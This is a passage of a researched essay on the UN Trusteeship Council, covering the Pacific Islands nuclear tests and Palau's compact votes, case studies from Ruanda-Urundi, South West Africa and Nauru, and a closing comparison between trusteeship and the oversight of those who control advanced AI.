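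Both settlements still have opponents. In September 2020 militants who wanted independence for "Western Togoland" attacked two police stations in Ghana, and separatists have been fighting the government in the English-speaking part of Cameroon. Heise (2024) argues in *Securitising Decolonisation* that the UN's failure to resolve the unification question helped create the conditions for such conflict. More recent grievances, including neglect by central governments, matter too. The leading separatist group in Ghana has rejected proposals to campaign for a referendum on secession. It cites the risk of manipulation, but Heise thinks the more likely reason is that it knows it would lose.

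## The Pacific Islands from nuclear tests to 1994

The United States wanted the former Japanese islands of Micronesia mainly for military reasons, and the UN Charter allowed for this. Article 82 lets a trusteeship agreement designate all or part of a territory as a strategic area, where the Security Council carries out all UN functions under Article 83. The Trusteeship Council helps with political, economic, social and educational matters, but only "without prejudice to security considerations". The United States had a veto in the Security Council, so its supervisor could do little without its consent.

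The Security Council unanimously approved the American draft in its *21 (1947). Resolution of 2 April 1947* (1947). The agreement let the United States build bases, station forces and apply its own laws in the islands. It could also favour its own companies, as long as it treated those of all other UN members alike. Nobody could change or end the agreement without American consent. In return, the United States promised to protect the inhabitants' health and to protect them "against the loss of their lands and resources".

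Article 13 of the agreement applied the Charter's usual rules on reports, petitions and visits, except in areas that the United States closed for security reasons, where it could decide how far those rules applied. In December 1947 the United States notified the Security Council about Eniwetok Atoll, according to the American court case *Pauling v. McElroy*. It moved the atoll's people to Ujelang so that it could test nuclear weapons at Eniwetok. It had already moved the people of Bikini in 1946, before the trusteeship began.

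### Supervision on the Security Council's behalf

In March 1949 the Security Council asked the Trusteeship Council to take over the non-military side of supervision. The Trusteeship Council then examined reports and petitions and sent missions, much as it did for other trust territories, but it reported to the Security Council, which did not act on its advice. The United Nations' *Article 83*, which covers 1969 to 1978, records that the Security Council took no action on the reports it received, "as in past years".

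In those years, the Trusteeship Council considered 53 written petitions and 50 speakers in groups, took note of them, and adopted no resolution on the substance of any petition. Many of the petitions concerned war damage, military land or the displaced people of Bikini and Eniwetok.

In 1974 a member of the Congress of Micronesia, the islands' elected legislature, asked the Council to recommend limits on the American High Commissioner's veto over local laws. The High Commissioner replied that the legislature had passed only three bills over his veto in five years, one of which had become law. His figures did not include any bills the legislature had given up after a first veto. France suggested that the United States tell the Council in future what it had done about such requests, and the Council's president drew the American delegation's attention to the idea.

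The visiting missions also came to draw members from fewer countries. The Soviet Union complained that the majority had repeatedly kept it out of them, and its first invitation to nominate a member was for the 1973 mission. In 1976 only France and Britain, two American allies, supplied members. That year the Council also voted 3 to 1 to stop reporting to the General Assembly, since the only remaining territory was strategic. The United States, France and Britain interpreted Article 83 soundly, but the decision deprived the islanders of a forum where the United States had no veto.

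### The petition of April 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Bravo. The explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, where people suffered burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts.

Marshallese leaders completed a petition on 20 April. The copy in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) lists eleven members of a committee that acted for the Marshallese Congress between sessions, followed by 100 other citizens. The organisers offered more names but said that collecting them by ship would take about three months. They feared further injuries and the loss of more islands, and wrote of their people, "Take away their land and their spirits go also." They did not oppose American rule, and praised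 the administration as "by far the most agreeable one in our memory".

The petitioners first asked for an immediate end to the tests. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of everyone in the world, and could not take place elsewhere, they asked the United States to:

- move people and their valuables to a safe distance before each explosion;
- teach islanders how to protect themselves, since the people of Rongelap had drunk contaminated water without knowing the danger;
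- set aside enough money to pay for land, houses and possessions if people had to move;
- train Marshallese medical workers to detect and avoid the dangers.

Dwight Heine, the islands' superintendent of schools, had helped write the petition and spoke for the petitioners in New York in July. He sat with the American delegation as an adviser, which let him attend the meeting but also tied him to the government he was asking to stop nuclear testing.

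### What the Council resolved

The Standing Committee on Petitions considered three draft resolutions and adopted none. All three then went to the full Council. The votes come from Gerig's State Department memorandum, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, and are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Draft | Committee | Full Council |
|---|---|---|
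| Soviet Union: stop the tests | 1–3–2 | 1–9–2 |
| India: seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice, and stop the tests until it arrives | 2–3–1 | 2–7–3 on the main paragraphs |
| Belgium, Britain and France: take precautions | 3–3–0 | 9–3–0 |

The Council adopted the third draft on 15 July as resolution 1082 (XIV), according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954). The British government described the resolution to Fenner Brockway, the member of parliament who had earlier asked about the Meru eviction. It told him that, under the resolution, if the United States considered more tests necessary for world peace and security, it should take precautions, including those the petitioners had requested, to ensure that no inhabitants were endangered again (Hansard, 1954).

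The petitioners had offered to accept precautions only if the tests were absolutely necessary and no other site was available. The resolution let the United States decide whether the tests were necessary, so nobody independent checked whether the condition was met. The resolution did not directly endorse the tests, although the Australian Associated Press's *United Nations Approve U.S. Atom Experiments in Marshall Islands* reported that the Council had recommended continuing them.

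All six administering states voted for the resolution, as did China, El Salvador and Haiti, which administered no territories. Only India, Syria and the Soviet Union voted against. The Council's equal numbers of administering and non-administering states therefore do not explain the result. The resolution would also have passed 8 to 3 without the American vote.

### Keeping the tests out of court

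The United States worried more about India's proposal than the vote suggests. It argued publicly that both the Charter and the trusteeship agreement required the territory to "play its part" in maintaining peace and security, and that nuclear tests served this purpose. The agreement's promises to protect health and land supported the opposite view, and no court ever decided which should prevail.

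Privately, American officials were less confident. In a memorandum, *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, the State Department lawyer Meeker (1954) called the overall position "not invincible" and advised making every effort to keep the question from the Court. The US State Department's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion* gave the same advice, warning that even a non-binding opinion could put the United States in the awkward position of ignoring the Court. The department asked friendly governments for support and planned to insist on a two-thirds vote, but the issue did not arise at that Assembly.

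In 1958 Marshall Islanders sued over the nuclear tests in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. That year, in *Pauling v. McElroy*, the court held that they could not challenge the tests under the US Constitution because they were foreigners living outside the United States. Under the trusteeship, the United States governed them, but they did not have the legal protection of American citizens.

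### A second petition and another site

The Marshallese committee repeated its petition in March 1956, this time through the visiting mission chaired by Sir John Macpherson. *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956) reproduces the petition with a draft of the American reply. The committee said that the United States had ignored its first request but had partly met the second. The people of Rongelap had good housing and medical care, though they were still living away from home. Nobody had compensated the owners of Bikini and Eniwetok.

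The draft reply said that President Eisenhower himself had decided to hold more tests, after a study found no other technically suitable site with safeguards as complete. It promised air and sea patrols, better forecasts of fallout, monitors on 16 islands and training for local medical workers. It also admitted that Marshall Islanders had reason to be dissatisfied, because the government had settled land claims in other districts first.

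On 29 March the Council adopted a resolution by 9 votes to 4, with India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria voting against. The Council again called for precautions and asked for the just claims from Bikini and Eniwetok to be settled urgently. The tests resumed that spring. The United States carried out 67 tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, 50 of them after the Council's first resolution.

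The petitions brought some benefits. The US State Department, in a letter to another agency, stressed the importance of keeping the promises to the islanders promptly, so that American delegates could answer charges at the UN. No later accident was as severe as Bravo. But the United States let the people of Rongelap return in 1957, and they left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination.

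UN supervision had a clearer effect in 1961, when the United States was preparing to resume atmospheric tests. *Nuclear Tests in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (Betts, 1961) records a meeting at which officials agreed to consider Johnston Island and Christmas Island first. Six days later, Secretary of State Rusk urged the Atomic Energy Commission to avoid the trust territory. In *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg*, he argued that the United States would have to defend such tests at the UN and that the International Court of Justice might order it to stop. He also feared losing the goodwill of islanders who would one day vote on their future.

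In 1962 the United States tested near Johnston and Christmas Islands instead of in the trust territory. Eniwetok was harder to use by then because the Air Force had taken it over for missile work, but the government could have taken it back. It therefore seems to have avoided the trust territory because testing there would have been politically embarrassing, seven years after the Council had declined to ask it to test elsewhere. The move also shifted some of the risk to Christmas Island, a British colony that was not under trusteeship.

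### Claims over the tests today

The Marshall Islands left trusteeship in 1986 under a compact of free association, which included a $150 million fund as a full settlement of claims over the nuclear tests. A tribunal set up under the settlement later awarded far more than the fund could pay. In 2023 the islands' exclusion from a proposed American compensation plan caused anger, according to PINA's *Marshalls 'astounded' at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023).

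On 1 October 2026 the UN human rights office presented a report on the tests to the Human Rights Council. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) reports that the office called for reparations, the release of classified records, and an acknowledgement from the UN body that had allowed the tests to continue. Jucan's *Insulele pe care SUA și-au testat armele nucleare sunt din nou* (2026) adds that the office urged the United States to provide medical care. The Marshall Islands had written to the Trusteeship Council in December 2025, and in November 2026 it also had regional support, according to PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026). None of these steps obliges the United States to pay more.

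### One territory becomes four

The islands' six districts did not all want the same future. The Northern Marianas wanted to join the United States. Their legislature once told the UN that they would secede with or without its approval, "by force of arms if necessary". In June 1975 about 79 percent of voters there chose to become an American commonwealth. A mission from Australia, France and Britain observed the vote.

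The Soviet Union opposed the mission because it thought observing the vote would help the United States break up the territory. The General Assembly had favoured keeping trust territories whole, and the United States had an obvious interest in the result. But keeping the territory together would have meant overruling a large majority in the Marianas. Counting all the votes together in the British Cameroons would likewise have overruled the majority in the north.

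In July 1978 the other districts voted on a constitution for a single Micronesian state. Palau rejected it by 55 percent to 45, according to *Elections, Compact, and Assassination in Palau* (1988). The Marshall Islands rejected it too, and the districts that accepted it became the Federated States of Micronesia.

These three new governments each negotiated a compact of free association with the United States. Under a compact, the islands govern themselves and conduct their own foreign relations, while the United States provides money and controls their defence. The Marshall Islands' compact took effect in October 1986, Micronesia's in November 1986, and Palau's in 1994.

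### Palau's nuclear clause

In 1979 Palau wrote its own constitution, and 92 percent of voters approved it. The constitution banned nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from the country unless 75 percent of voters agreed to an exception. The compact barred the United States from using, testing or storing such weapons in Palau. But it also let the United States send ships and aircraft there without saying whether they carried nuclear weapons, so Palau could not know whether its ban was being broken.

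Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990. Each time, a majority of about 60 to 73 percent supported it, short of the 75 percent needed for approval. In February 1986, when 72 percent voted for it, both governments said they would accept the result anyway, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Palau votes to keep American defence*. Palau's president certified the approval as constitutional, according to a message to Congress on the US Justice Department's website, but Palau's Supreme Court held that the compact still needed 75 percent.

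The Palauan government then tried to change the rule. In mid-1987 it laid off about 900 public employees, saying it had run out of money. In August voters approved an amendment allowing a simple majority to pass the compact, and then approved the compact. Opponents who challenged this in court faced threats. Attackers firebombed one opponent's house and killed another's father. The courts struck down the amendment in 1988.

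A second attempt to remove the 75 percent rule succeeded in November 1992. An amendment needed only a majority of the votes overall and majorities in three quarters of Palau's states, not 75 percent of the vote. On 9 November 1993 the compact passed with about 68 percent of the vote, a smaller share than the one that had fallen short in February 1986.

### A free choice or a repeated question

In the proclamation that brought the compact into effect, Clinton pointed out that Palau's government had approved it constitutionally and that the UN had observed the 1993 vote. The earlier results support this view. Most voters had wanted the compact since 1983, but little more than a quarter had been able to block it. The courts had also enforced the constitution against both governments, so Palau's institutions were not simply following American wishes.

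Critics objected to the pressure on Palau and the repeated votes. Guin (1990), in *Palau Still Resists Pentagon's Pressure*, described two decades of American demands for access to Palau's land and waters. Nuclear Monitor's *Palau* (1994) accused Washington of pressing the islands to hold one referendum after another. The compact offered about $450 million in aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory*. Palau had roughly 15,000 people and depended on American money. Because a "no" vote left Palau under trusteeship and allowed another vote later, one "yes" was enough to settle the matter. After one of the failed votes, observers writing for Cultural Survival reported that polling day was calm and well run, but that every voter they spoke to had felt under great pressure.

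The UN did little to relieve that pressure. When the United States invited a mission to Palau in the late 1980s, the Soviet Union objected that the visit might push Palauans towards a compact they had already rejected. *Trusteeship Council mission observes conditions in Palau* records that the Council approved the mission by 3 votes to 1, with the United States, France and Britain in favour, and sent two people, one French and one British.

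Palauans probably chose the compact, since a majority supported it in eight votes. The case that they freely gave up their nuclear ban is weaker. They had deliberately made the ban hard to set aside, and they agreed to relax the rule protecting it only after a decade in which keeping that rule had meant going without the compact's money and staying under trusteeship.

### Resolutions 683 and 956

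In May 1986 the Trusteeship Council found that the United States had met its obligations and that all four peoples had freely chosen their future. The Soviet Union voted against the finding. Article 83 gave the final decision to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In November the United States declared the trust over for the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and the Northern Marianas without asking the Security Council, which left their legal status open to dispute.

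The Security Council ended the trusteeship for those three territories on 22 December 1990, after relations with the Soviet Union had improved. Resolution 683 passed by 14 votes to 1. Cuba voted against it because it thought the Council should first have heard from islanders who opposed the decision. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia joined the UN in 1991.

The resolution also expressed hope that Palau's people would be able to choose their future freely. On 10 November 1994, six weeks after the compact took effect, the Security Council unanimously declared in resolution 956 that they had done so, and ended the last trusteeship.

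## Whether supervision changed how territories were governed

The argument that the Trusteeship Council changed how governments ran trust territories depends on three claims: supervision revealed facts that governments would not have volunteered, publicity about those facts hurt the governments, and the governments changed their decisions to avoid that harm. If any of these is false, the reforms in the trust territories had other causes. The reforms that followed visiting missions do not prove that the Council had influence, because governments had often planned them already. The argument can also be tested against whipping in Ruanda-Urundi, South Africa's refusal of trusteeship, phosphate mining on Nauru and the history of neighbouring colonies.

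### Whipping in Ruanda-Urundi

When the Council's first regular mission reached Ruanda-Urundi in 1948, Belgian law still allowed whipping in prisons, in the lowest rank of the army, and as discipline for chiefs' police. African courts could also order it where custom prescribed it. Belgium had cut the maximum from 24 lashes to 12 and then to 8.

In practice, whipping went well beyond what the law allowed. According to the mission's report, published by the United Nations, nearly all the Africans it questioned reacted in a way that suggested whipping was common. Chiefs, their subordinates and even some European officials used it, especially to make people grow compulsory crops or work on the roads. The Belgian authorities knew this was illegal but seemed to "wink at it". An annual report that described the law accurately would have missed this, so the visit revealed something new.

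The mission's members disagreed about whipping. Lin of China and Woodbridge of Costa Rica wanted Belgium to abolish it immediately and everywhere. Laurentie of France and Chinnery of Australia, whose countries administered trust territories, were willing to consider an exception for prisons. Belgian officials said that a short prison sentence without whipping did not deter Africans, and the chiefs the mission consulted also wanted to keep whipping in prisons.

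In October 1949, the Fourth Committee called on Britain, Australia and Belgium to abolish corporal punishment in their trust territories at once, despite strong opposition from Britain and South Africa, according to Papers Past's *Rule in Trust Territories*, a news report from the time. In March 1950, the Trusteeship Council asked for abolition "as soon as possible". The General Assembly took the matter up again that December, and Britain answered in November 1951 with a memorandum, which the UN library lists as United Nations' *Abolition of Corporal Punishment in Trust Territories* (1951).

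In May 1957 Belgium told the UN Trusteeship Council that whipping survived only as a way of keeping order in prisons. It said it had begun experiments in three prisons aimed at ending the practice and hoped to abolish it completely soon. If this was accurate, most legal uses of whipping had ended in nine years. UN pressure probably helped, although Belgium had been reducing the punishment before the UN existed. But prisoners could still be whipped nearly eight years after the Fourth Committee had called for immediate abolition, and Belgium's statement did not show that chiefs had stopped whipping people illegally.

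Compulsory farm labour was one of the main reasons for illegal whipping. Ruanda ended the labour requirement in 1958 at the suggestion of its own High Council, an African body, as Burma's delegate noted in debate (United Nations, 1959). Belgium's special representative said that Urundi could end it too, but that Urundi's High Council would have to ask first.

### What visitors found and what they missed

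The 1948 mission also found that the five members meant to represent Africans on the 22-member council advising the territory's governor were all European missionaries or officials. Local officials gave several reasons, including that they could not appoint one of the territory's two kings without the other, who they said was less capable and spoke poor French. The mission had met both kings and thought they could take part usefully.

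Belgium gave both kings seats on the advisory council in 1949. This is fairly good evidence that the mission had influence, since its advice was specific, officials had just been defending the practice of not appointing Africans, and the change came within about a year. But officials had already said they would consider appointing Africans at some point, so the mission may only have brought the date forward. Belgium also conceded little, because the council could only advise.

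Debates in New York could also bring out facts. In 1957 Syria proposed that Belgium consider the profits of different groups when raising revenue in Ruanda-Urundi. Belgium replied that Africans paid about 40 francs a head in direct taxes each year and non-Africans about 9,000. Syria's delegate answered that these figures meant little when a small minority held the territory's wealth. His proposal lost by 7 votes to 6, but the debate had put Belgium's figures on the public record.

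Fear limited what visiting missions could learn. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Report on Ruanda-Urundi* (1958) describes anonymous letters from people who said they were afraid of prosecution or persecution. The 1957 mission suspected that some of the writers had just lost private disputes, and Belgium denied ever punishing anyone for petitioning. But the mission's members were struck by how reluctant people were to contradict official views in front of them.

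The same mission collected important evidence of the dispute between Hutu and Tutsi in Ruanda but underestimated how dangerous it was. It reported that the Hutu, the farming majority, were beginning to challenge the power of the Tutsi, the cattle-owning aristocracy, and it printed a Hutu manifesto and a statement by Ruanda's largely Tutsi High Council. It warned of possible "serious difficulties", but also saw every reason to hope for a transition with little tension. In November 1959 violence broke out between the two groups, and many Tutsi fled.

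### The cost of being exposed

A government whose practices were exposed usually had to explain itself. About a week after Britain abstained on the Council's March 1950 resolution on whipping, Emrys Hughes, a member of parliament, asked the Colonial Secretary, James Griffiths, why. Griffiths replied that Britain objected to other parts of the resolution and had supported abolishing whipping in Tanganyika and the Cameroons (Hansard, 1950). The government was only slightly embarrassed, but it had made a public commitment that critics could quote later.

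South Africa seems to have expected UN supervision to do serious harm to its interests. It refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship, sent the UN only one report on the territory, for 1946, and announced in 1949 that it would send no more. It would have had little reason to resist so firmly if it had thought supervision harmless.

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice, and in July 1950 the Court said that South Africa did not have to accept trusteeship but was still bound by its mandate. South Africa therefore had to send reports and petitions to the UN, which had taken over the League of Nations' supervisory role. The Court reasoned that the inhabitants' rights could not be "effectively safeguarded without international supervision".

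South Africa still refused to cooperate. In 1953 the Assembly created a Committee on South West Africa, which accepted petitions directly and examined them without the government's comments. The Trusteeship Council's petitions committee later declined to examine petitions without government comments when France and Britain stopped answering the Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC).

The International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956) held, by 8 votes to 5, that the new committee could also hear petitioners in person. Opponents thought this went too far, because the League had never allowed hearings and the Court had said in 1950 that UN supervision should not exceed the League's. The Court answered that the League's Council had the power to allow hearings, though it never did, and that the Assembly had inherited that power. Hearings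 could even help South Africa, because the committee might otherwise accept untested written accusations.

The opinions allowed the UN to keep collecting evidence, but South Africa kept control of the territory and extended apartheid there. The Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, but South West Africa became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990, according to a United Nations list. By then, every former mandate that had become a trust territory, except the Pacific Islands, had been independent or part of an independent state for more than 14 years.

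Trusteeship explains at most part of this difference. South Africa bordered the territory, had many white settlers there and wanted to absorb it. It refused trusteeship for that reason, and might have defied a trusteeship agreement just as it defied the Court. The governments that accepted trusteeship were probably already more willing to leave.

### Phosphate mining on Nauru

Australia, Britain and New Zealand, which held the trusteeship of Nauru, continued mining the island for years while the facts about the mining were public. They owned the British Phosphate Commissioners, which ran the mines and supplied the three countries' farmers with fertiliser, generally below the world price. Mining removed the soil and left fields of coral pinnacles where people could not farm or easily build.

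The Trusteeship Council followed the mining through reports and visits. For years, much of the discussion was about where the Nauruans might go when the phosphate ran out. In 1964 they turned down an offer of Curtis Island, off the Australian coast, because they could not have governed themselves there as a separate people. The General Assembly asked in 1965 and 1966 for steps to make the mined land habitable again, but the three governments did not restore it. Restoration would have been expensive, and disregarding the UN resolutions did them much less harm than giving up cheap phosphate would have.

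Petitions may have helped the Nauruans in negotiations. Their Head Chief, Hammer DeRoburt, sent the Council three about stalled talks over the island's phosphate. According to the United Nations, he proposed withdrawing them in 1967 because the talks had resumed, and the Council took no action. Nauru bought the phosphate industry and became independent in January 1968. The petitions were only one source of pressure, since the administering governments also had to settle who would own the phosphate before they could leave.

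In May 1989 Nauru sued Australia over the land mined before independence. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992), Australia argued, among other things, that the Nauruans had waived their claims before independence. The Court rejected this and nearly all of Australia's other objections, so the case could go ahead. Unlike Cameroon in the Northern Cameroons case, Nauru wanted reparation, which a judgment could still provide after the trust had ended.

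The two countries settled before the Court ruled on who was responsible. Under the Pacific Islands Treaty Series' *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993), Australia promised A$107 million:

- A$57 million in three payments by the end of August 1994;
- A$50 million over twenty years, at A$2.5 million a year adjusted for inflation.

Australia did not accept responsibility for restoring the land. Nauru gave up all further claims against Australia, Britain and New Zealand over the mining and their administration of the island. The International Court of Justice (1993) received notice of the settlement on 9 September.

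Comparing Nauru with the nearby island of Banaba suggests what difference trusteeship made. The same Commissioners mined Banaba, which belonged to a British colony and had never been under trusteeship. In the 1970s its people sued in an English court, which held that it could not enforce the duties Britain owed them as a governing power. The governments behind the Commissioners later offered A$10 million, but as on Nauru, the help came after the damage. Nauru could invoke obligations under its trusteeship agreement, which the Banabans could not do. But Nauru was also an independent state, and only states can bring cases before the International Court.

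### Trust territories and their neighbours

If supervision made governments leave sooner, trust territories should have become independent before similar colonies nearby. The dates do not show a consistent pattern.

| Territory | Status | Early elections | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | Trust territory | Legislature, 1958–59 | December 1961 |
| Uganda | British protectorate | Legislature, in most areas, 1958 | October 1962 |
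| Kenya | British colony | African seats in the legislature, 1957 | December 1963 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Trust territory | Local, men only, 1956 | July 1962, as two states |
| Belgian Congo | Belgian colony | Local, in some towns, 1957 | June 1960 |
| New Guinea | Trust territory | Legislature, all adults, 1964 | September 1975 |
| Papua | Australian colony | Legislature, all adults, 1964 | September 1975 |

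Tanganyika became independent ten months before Uganda and two years before Kenya. Trusteeship may have contributed, for instance by keeping Britain under pressure to name political targets. But Kenya had far more European settlers and had been through a long armed revolt, while Uganda's politicians were divided over the powers of the kingdom of Buganda. In Tanganyika, Julius Nyerere's party won almost everywhere. Tanganyika also did not lead in voting rights, since some Africans in Kenya could vote for members of the legislature before Africans in Tanganyika could.

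The Belgian Congo became independent two years before Ruanda-Urundi, although the trust territory had held local elections first. Belgium left the Congo in a hurry after riots in Léopoldville, the capital, in January 1959 (most estimates of the deaths range from 49 to 500, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Belgian Congo (1908-1960)*). The UN then slowed Belgium's departure from Ruanda-Urundi. In December 1960 the Assembly asked Belgium to postpone legislative elections planned for January 1961, and they took place that September. The delay was meant to allow for reconciliation, so earlier independence was not necessarily better for the inhabitants.

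The Trusteeship Council had not expected Ruanda-Urundi to become independent as soon as it did. In May 1957 the Council rejected, by 8 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, a Soviet proposal for self-government or independence there within five years. The territory became independent five years and eight weeks after the vote.

Australia governed Papua together with New Guinea, though only New Guinea was a trust territory, and the two became independent on the same day as one country. Their shared date therefore doesn't show that UN supervision made no difference. The 1962 UN mission to New Guinea pressed for an elected legislature, and Australia created one for both territories. If the mission sped up that reform, Papua benefited too, and comparing the two territories would not reveal the effect.

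Ruanda-Urundi was also linked to the Congo. The 1948 mission found that officials in Léopoldville decided the main lines of policy for Africans in the trust territory. In the Horn of Africa, the trust territory of Somaliland was similarly linked to British Somaliland, a neighbouring protectorate that was not under trusteeship. Politicians in the protectorate had asked for independence in time for a union with the trust territory, so the end of the trust helped the protectorate leave British rule. It became independent on 26 June 1960 and joined the former trust territory five days later.

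Comparing trust territories with colonies is also difficult because the UN supervised both, though it supervised colonies less closely. The Charter required governments to send the UN information on economic, social and educational conditions in their colonies, and from 1961 a special committee pressed for independence everywhere.

### Spending and the identity of the ruler

Spending is harder to compare than dates. In the mid-1950s Belgium lent Ruanda-Urundi 400 million Belgian francs a year, interest-free. The territory also drew on a welfare fund that Belgium created to repay the Congo's war costs, although Ruanda-Urundi had incurred none. Belgium may have been generous because it had to answer to the UN, but Ruanda-Urundi was also much poorer than the mineral-rich Congo and could not have paid for the same services itself.

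*Borders that Divide*, by Cogneau and Moradi, is more systematic. It uses the records of men who joined the British colonial army in the Gold Coast between 1908 and 1955 to compare people from British and French Togoland. The border divided areas whose people had been much alike. By the 1920s literacy and religion differed across it, but only in the south, where missionaries and schools were most active. Recent surveys still show these differences.

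Cogneau and Moradi partly attribute this to policy on mission schools. Britain subsidised the schools and gave them considerable freedom, while France imposed its own curriculum and language and closed or downgraded most of those that did not comply. Before the Second World War, the British Cameroons, also a mandate, spent as much on education as the richer Gold Coast, although its tax income per person was no higher than French Togoland's. Britain and France had accepted similar duties under the League, but each largely followed its own colonial policy.

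The study mostly covers the mandate period, when supervision was weaker. Because the League supervised both sides of the border, the study cannot show how much worse either side might have done without supervision. It does suggest that supervision was too weak to make the two governments run their schools in similar ways.

Averages for whole territories can also mislead. Ricart-Huguet (2021), in *The Origins of Colonial Investments in Former British and French Africa*, found that investment was very unequal within sixteen colonies. A trust territory might look neglected beside a neighbour only because the neighbour contained a port or a rich farming district. Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found large changes in the rate at which colonies left European empires. There were only eleven trust territories, and most left trusteeship during the same rush to independence,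 so a gap of a year or two in independence dates is weak evidence of any effect.

### Why Togoland was calmer than Cameroon

Comparing trust territories with each other avoids some of these problems. Togoland and Cameroon were both former German colonies that Britain and France had divided, and the same Council supervised them. Yet Togoland reached independence fairly peacefully, while French forces fought a UPC rebellion in Cameroon that continued after independence.

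Ketzmerick-Calandrino and Heise (2025), in *Temporalities of independence and closure*, use archives, Council debates and petitions to explain the difference. They argue that trusteeship gave people in Togoland more room for political action, while restrictive policies in Cameroon held back the campaign for independence. They also argue that timing affected which movements won international recognition.

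Events in the two French territories fit this argument. The Ewe petitioned early, when the Council had few petitions to deal with. France banned the UPC in the Cameroons but not the main unification party in Togoland, so that party could still win the 1958 election. In March 1959 the General Assembly agreed to end the French Cameroons trust on 1 January 1960 and rejected calls to hold new elections first, although it had insisted on an election in Togoland.

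The UPC's own choices also mattered. It demanded immediate independence, France distrusted its communist connections, and some of its members took up arms after the ban. A less restrictive policy might not have prevented all the violence. Still, the UN had more control over how each trust ended than over most other matters, and it used that control to secure a fair vote in only one of the two territories.

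### Faster independence, legitimacy or a platform

Supporters of the trusteeship system credit it with speeding up independence. Somaliland is their best case, because its agreement set a date for independence that Italy could not postpone alone. In Western Samoa, the annual report helped a sympathetic New Zealand official obtain one transfer of power after another. The argument is weaker for most of Africa, where Britain, France and Belgium left colonies and trust territories at about the same time.

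Critics think that supervision mainly made colonial rule look legitimate, but two cases count against this view. South Africa stayed out of the system, although it would have had good reason to join if the system had mainly provided approval, and France failed to get the UN to accept its 1956 referendum in Togoland. Critics can still point to the Council's resolution on nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, or to the 1957 mission to Ruanda-Urundi. That mission first credited Belgium's "slowly and prudently" planned reforms for the territory's progress, although three earlier missions had called political development slow or regretted its low priority. A government could quote such praise against its opponents.

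A third group of scholars focuses more on what nationalists gained than on what governments did. Petitions and hearings gave people under colonial rule an audience abroad, and the publicity could strengthen them at home, as it did for Nyerere and for the Meru farmers who lost their land. This effect did not require the Council to persuade a government, which may be why it appears even where the Council's resolutions achieved little. This account is probably the best supported of the three, though the effect depended on whether the government let a movement operate at home.

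Heise combines the second and third views in his history of the Togoland dispute. He calls the right to petition the UN a privilege that no other dependent peoples enjoyed to the same degree. The campaigners for unification kept their situation before the trusteeship bodies for more than a decade by describing it as a threat to security, but they did not get a united Togoland.

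## Whether the trusteeship comparison fits those who control advanced AI

The case for supervising the controllers of advanced AI as the Trusteeship Council supervised Administering Authorities rests on three claims: that they have power over people who did not choose them, that they say they use it for those people's benefit, and that they describe the arrangement as provisional. A company, foundation or state that controls a leading AI system and says it does so for others' benefit can be called a steward of advanced AI. The argument also depends on the principle that nobody who holds power on others' behalf should be the only judge of how well they use it. The International Court of Justice relied on a similar idea in its 1950 opinion on South West Africa. Few people would reject the principle, so most of the disagreement is about whether the three claims are true.

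### Power, benefit and an end

AI companies do not make laws or run courts, and their customers can usually switch to another product, whereas a farmer in Ruanda-Urundi could not choose another administrator in place of Belgium. But AI can affect people who never use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that accidents and misuse can cross borders, so a country cannot fully protect itself by regulating only its own developers. Several people who worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI co-wrote the paper.

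Most countries also have little say in the rules for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. Membership is only a rough measure of influence, but the claim that people did not choose this power seems broadly right, even though the power is narrower than a colonial government's.

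Some companies say they act for everyone. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, like a trustee, must put another person's interests first, so OpenAI made part of the comparison itself. Governments are less likely to talk this way. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims at American technological dominance and promises the benefits mainly to Americans, so the government is not claiming to be a trustee for foreigners.

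The claim that control is provisional is the weakest of the three. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. That would pass the lead to another developer, not to the people affected. According to TIME, OpenAI's leaders argued in May 2023 that the most powerful systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. But a company can accept inspectors and still expect to keep control indefinitely. The Administering Authorities had at least agreed that their rule should lead to self-government or independence.

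The full argument therefore fits only a few companies, and those only partly. Outside oversight can be justified without it, since governments regulate nuclear power stations because they are dangerous, regardless of whom the operators say they serve. The trusteeship comparison adds a standard for judging a steward. If a company says it serves humanity, a supervisor can ask for evidence, much as the Council asked what governments had done to prepare a territory for self-government. But a company can rewrite its own promise if it is hard to defend under questioning, whereas an Administering Authority needed the UN's approval to change its agreement.

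### Where the cases differ

| | Trust territories | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | The inhabitants of one place | People in most of the world, including many who do not use it |
| Basis for supervision | An agreement that the Administering Authority accepted and the UN approved | No comparable agreement |
| Who is in control | One Administering Authority for each territory | Several competing companies and states |
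| Where control should lead | Self-government or independence | Disputed |

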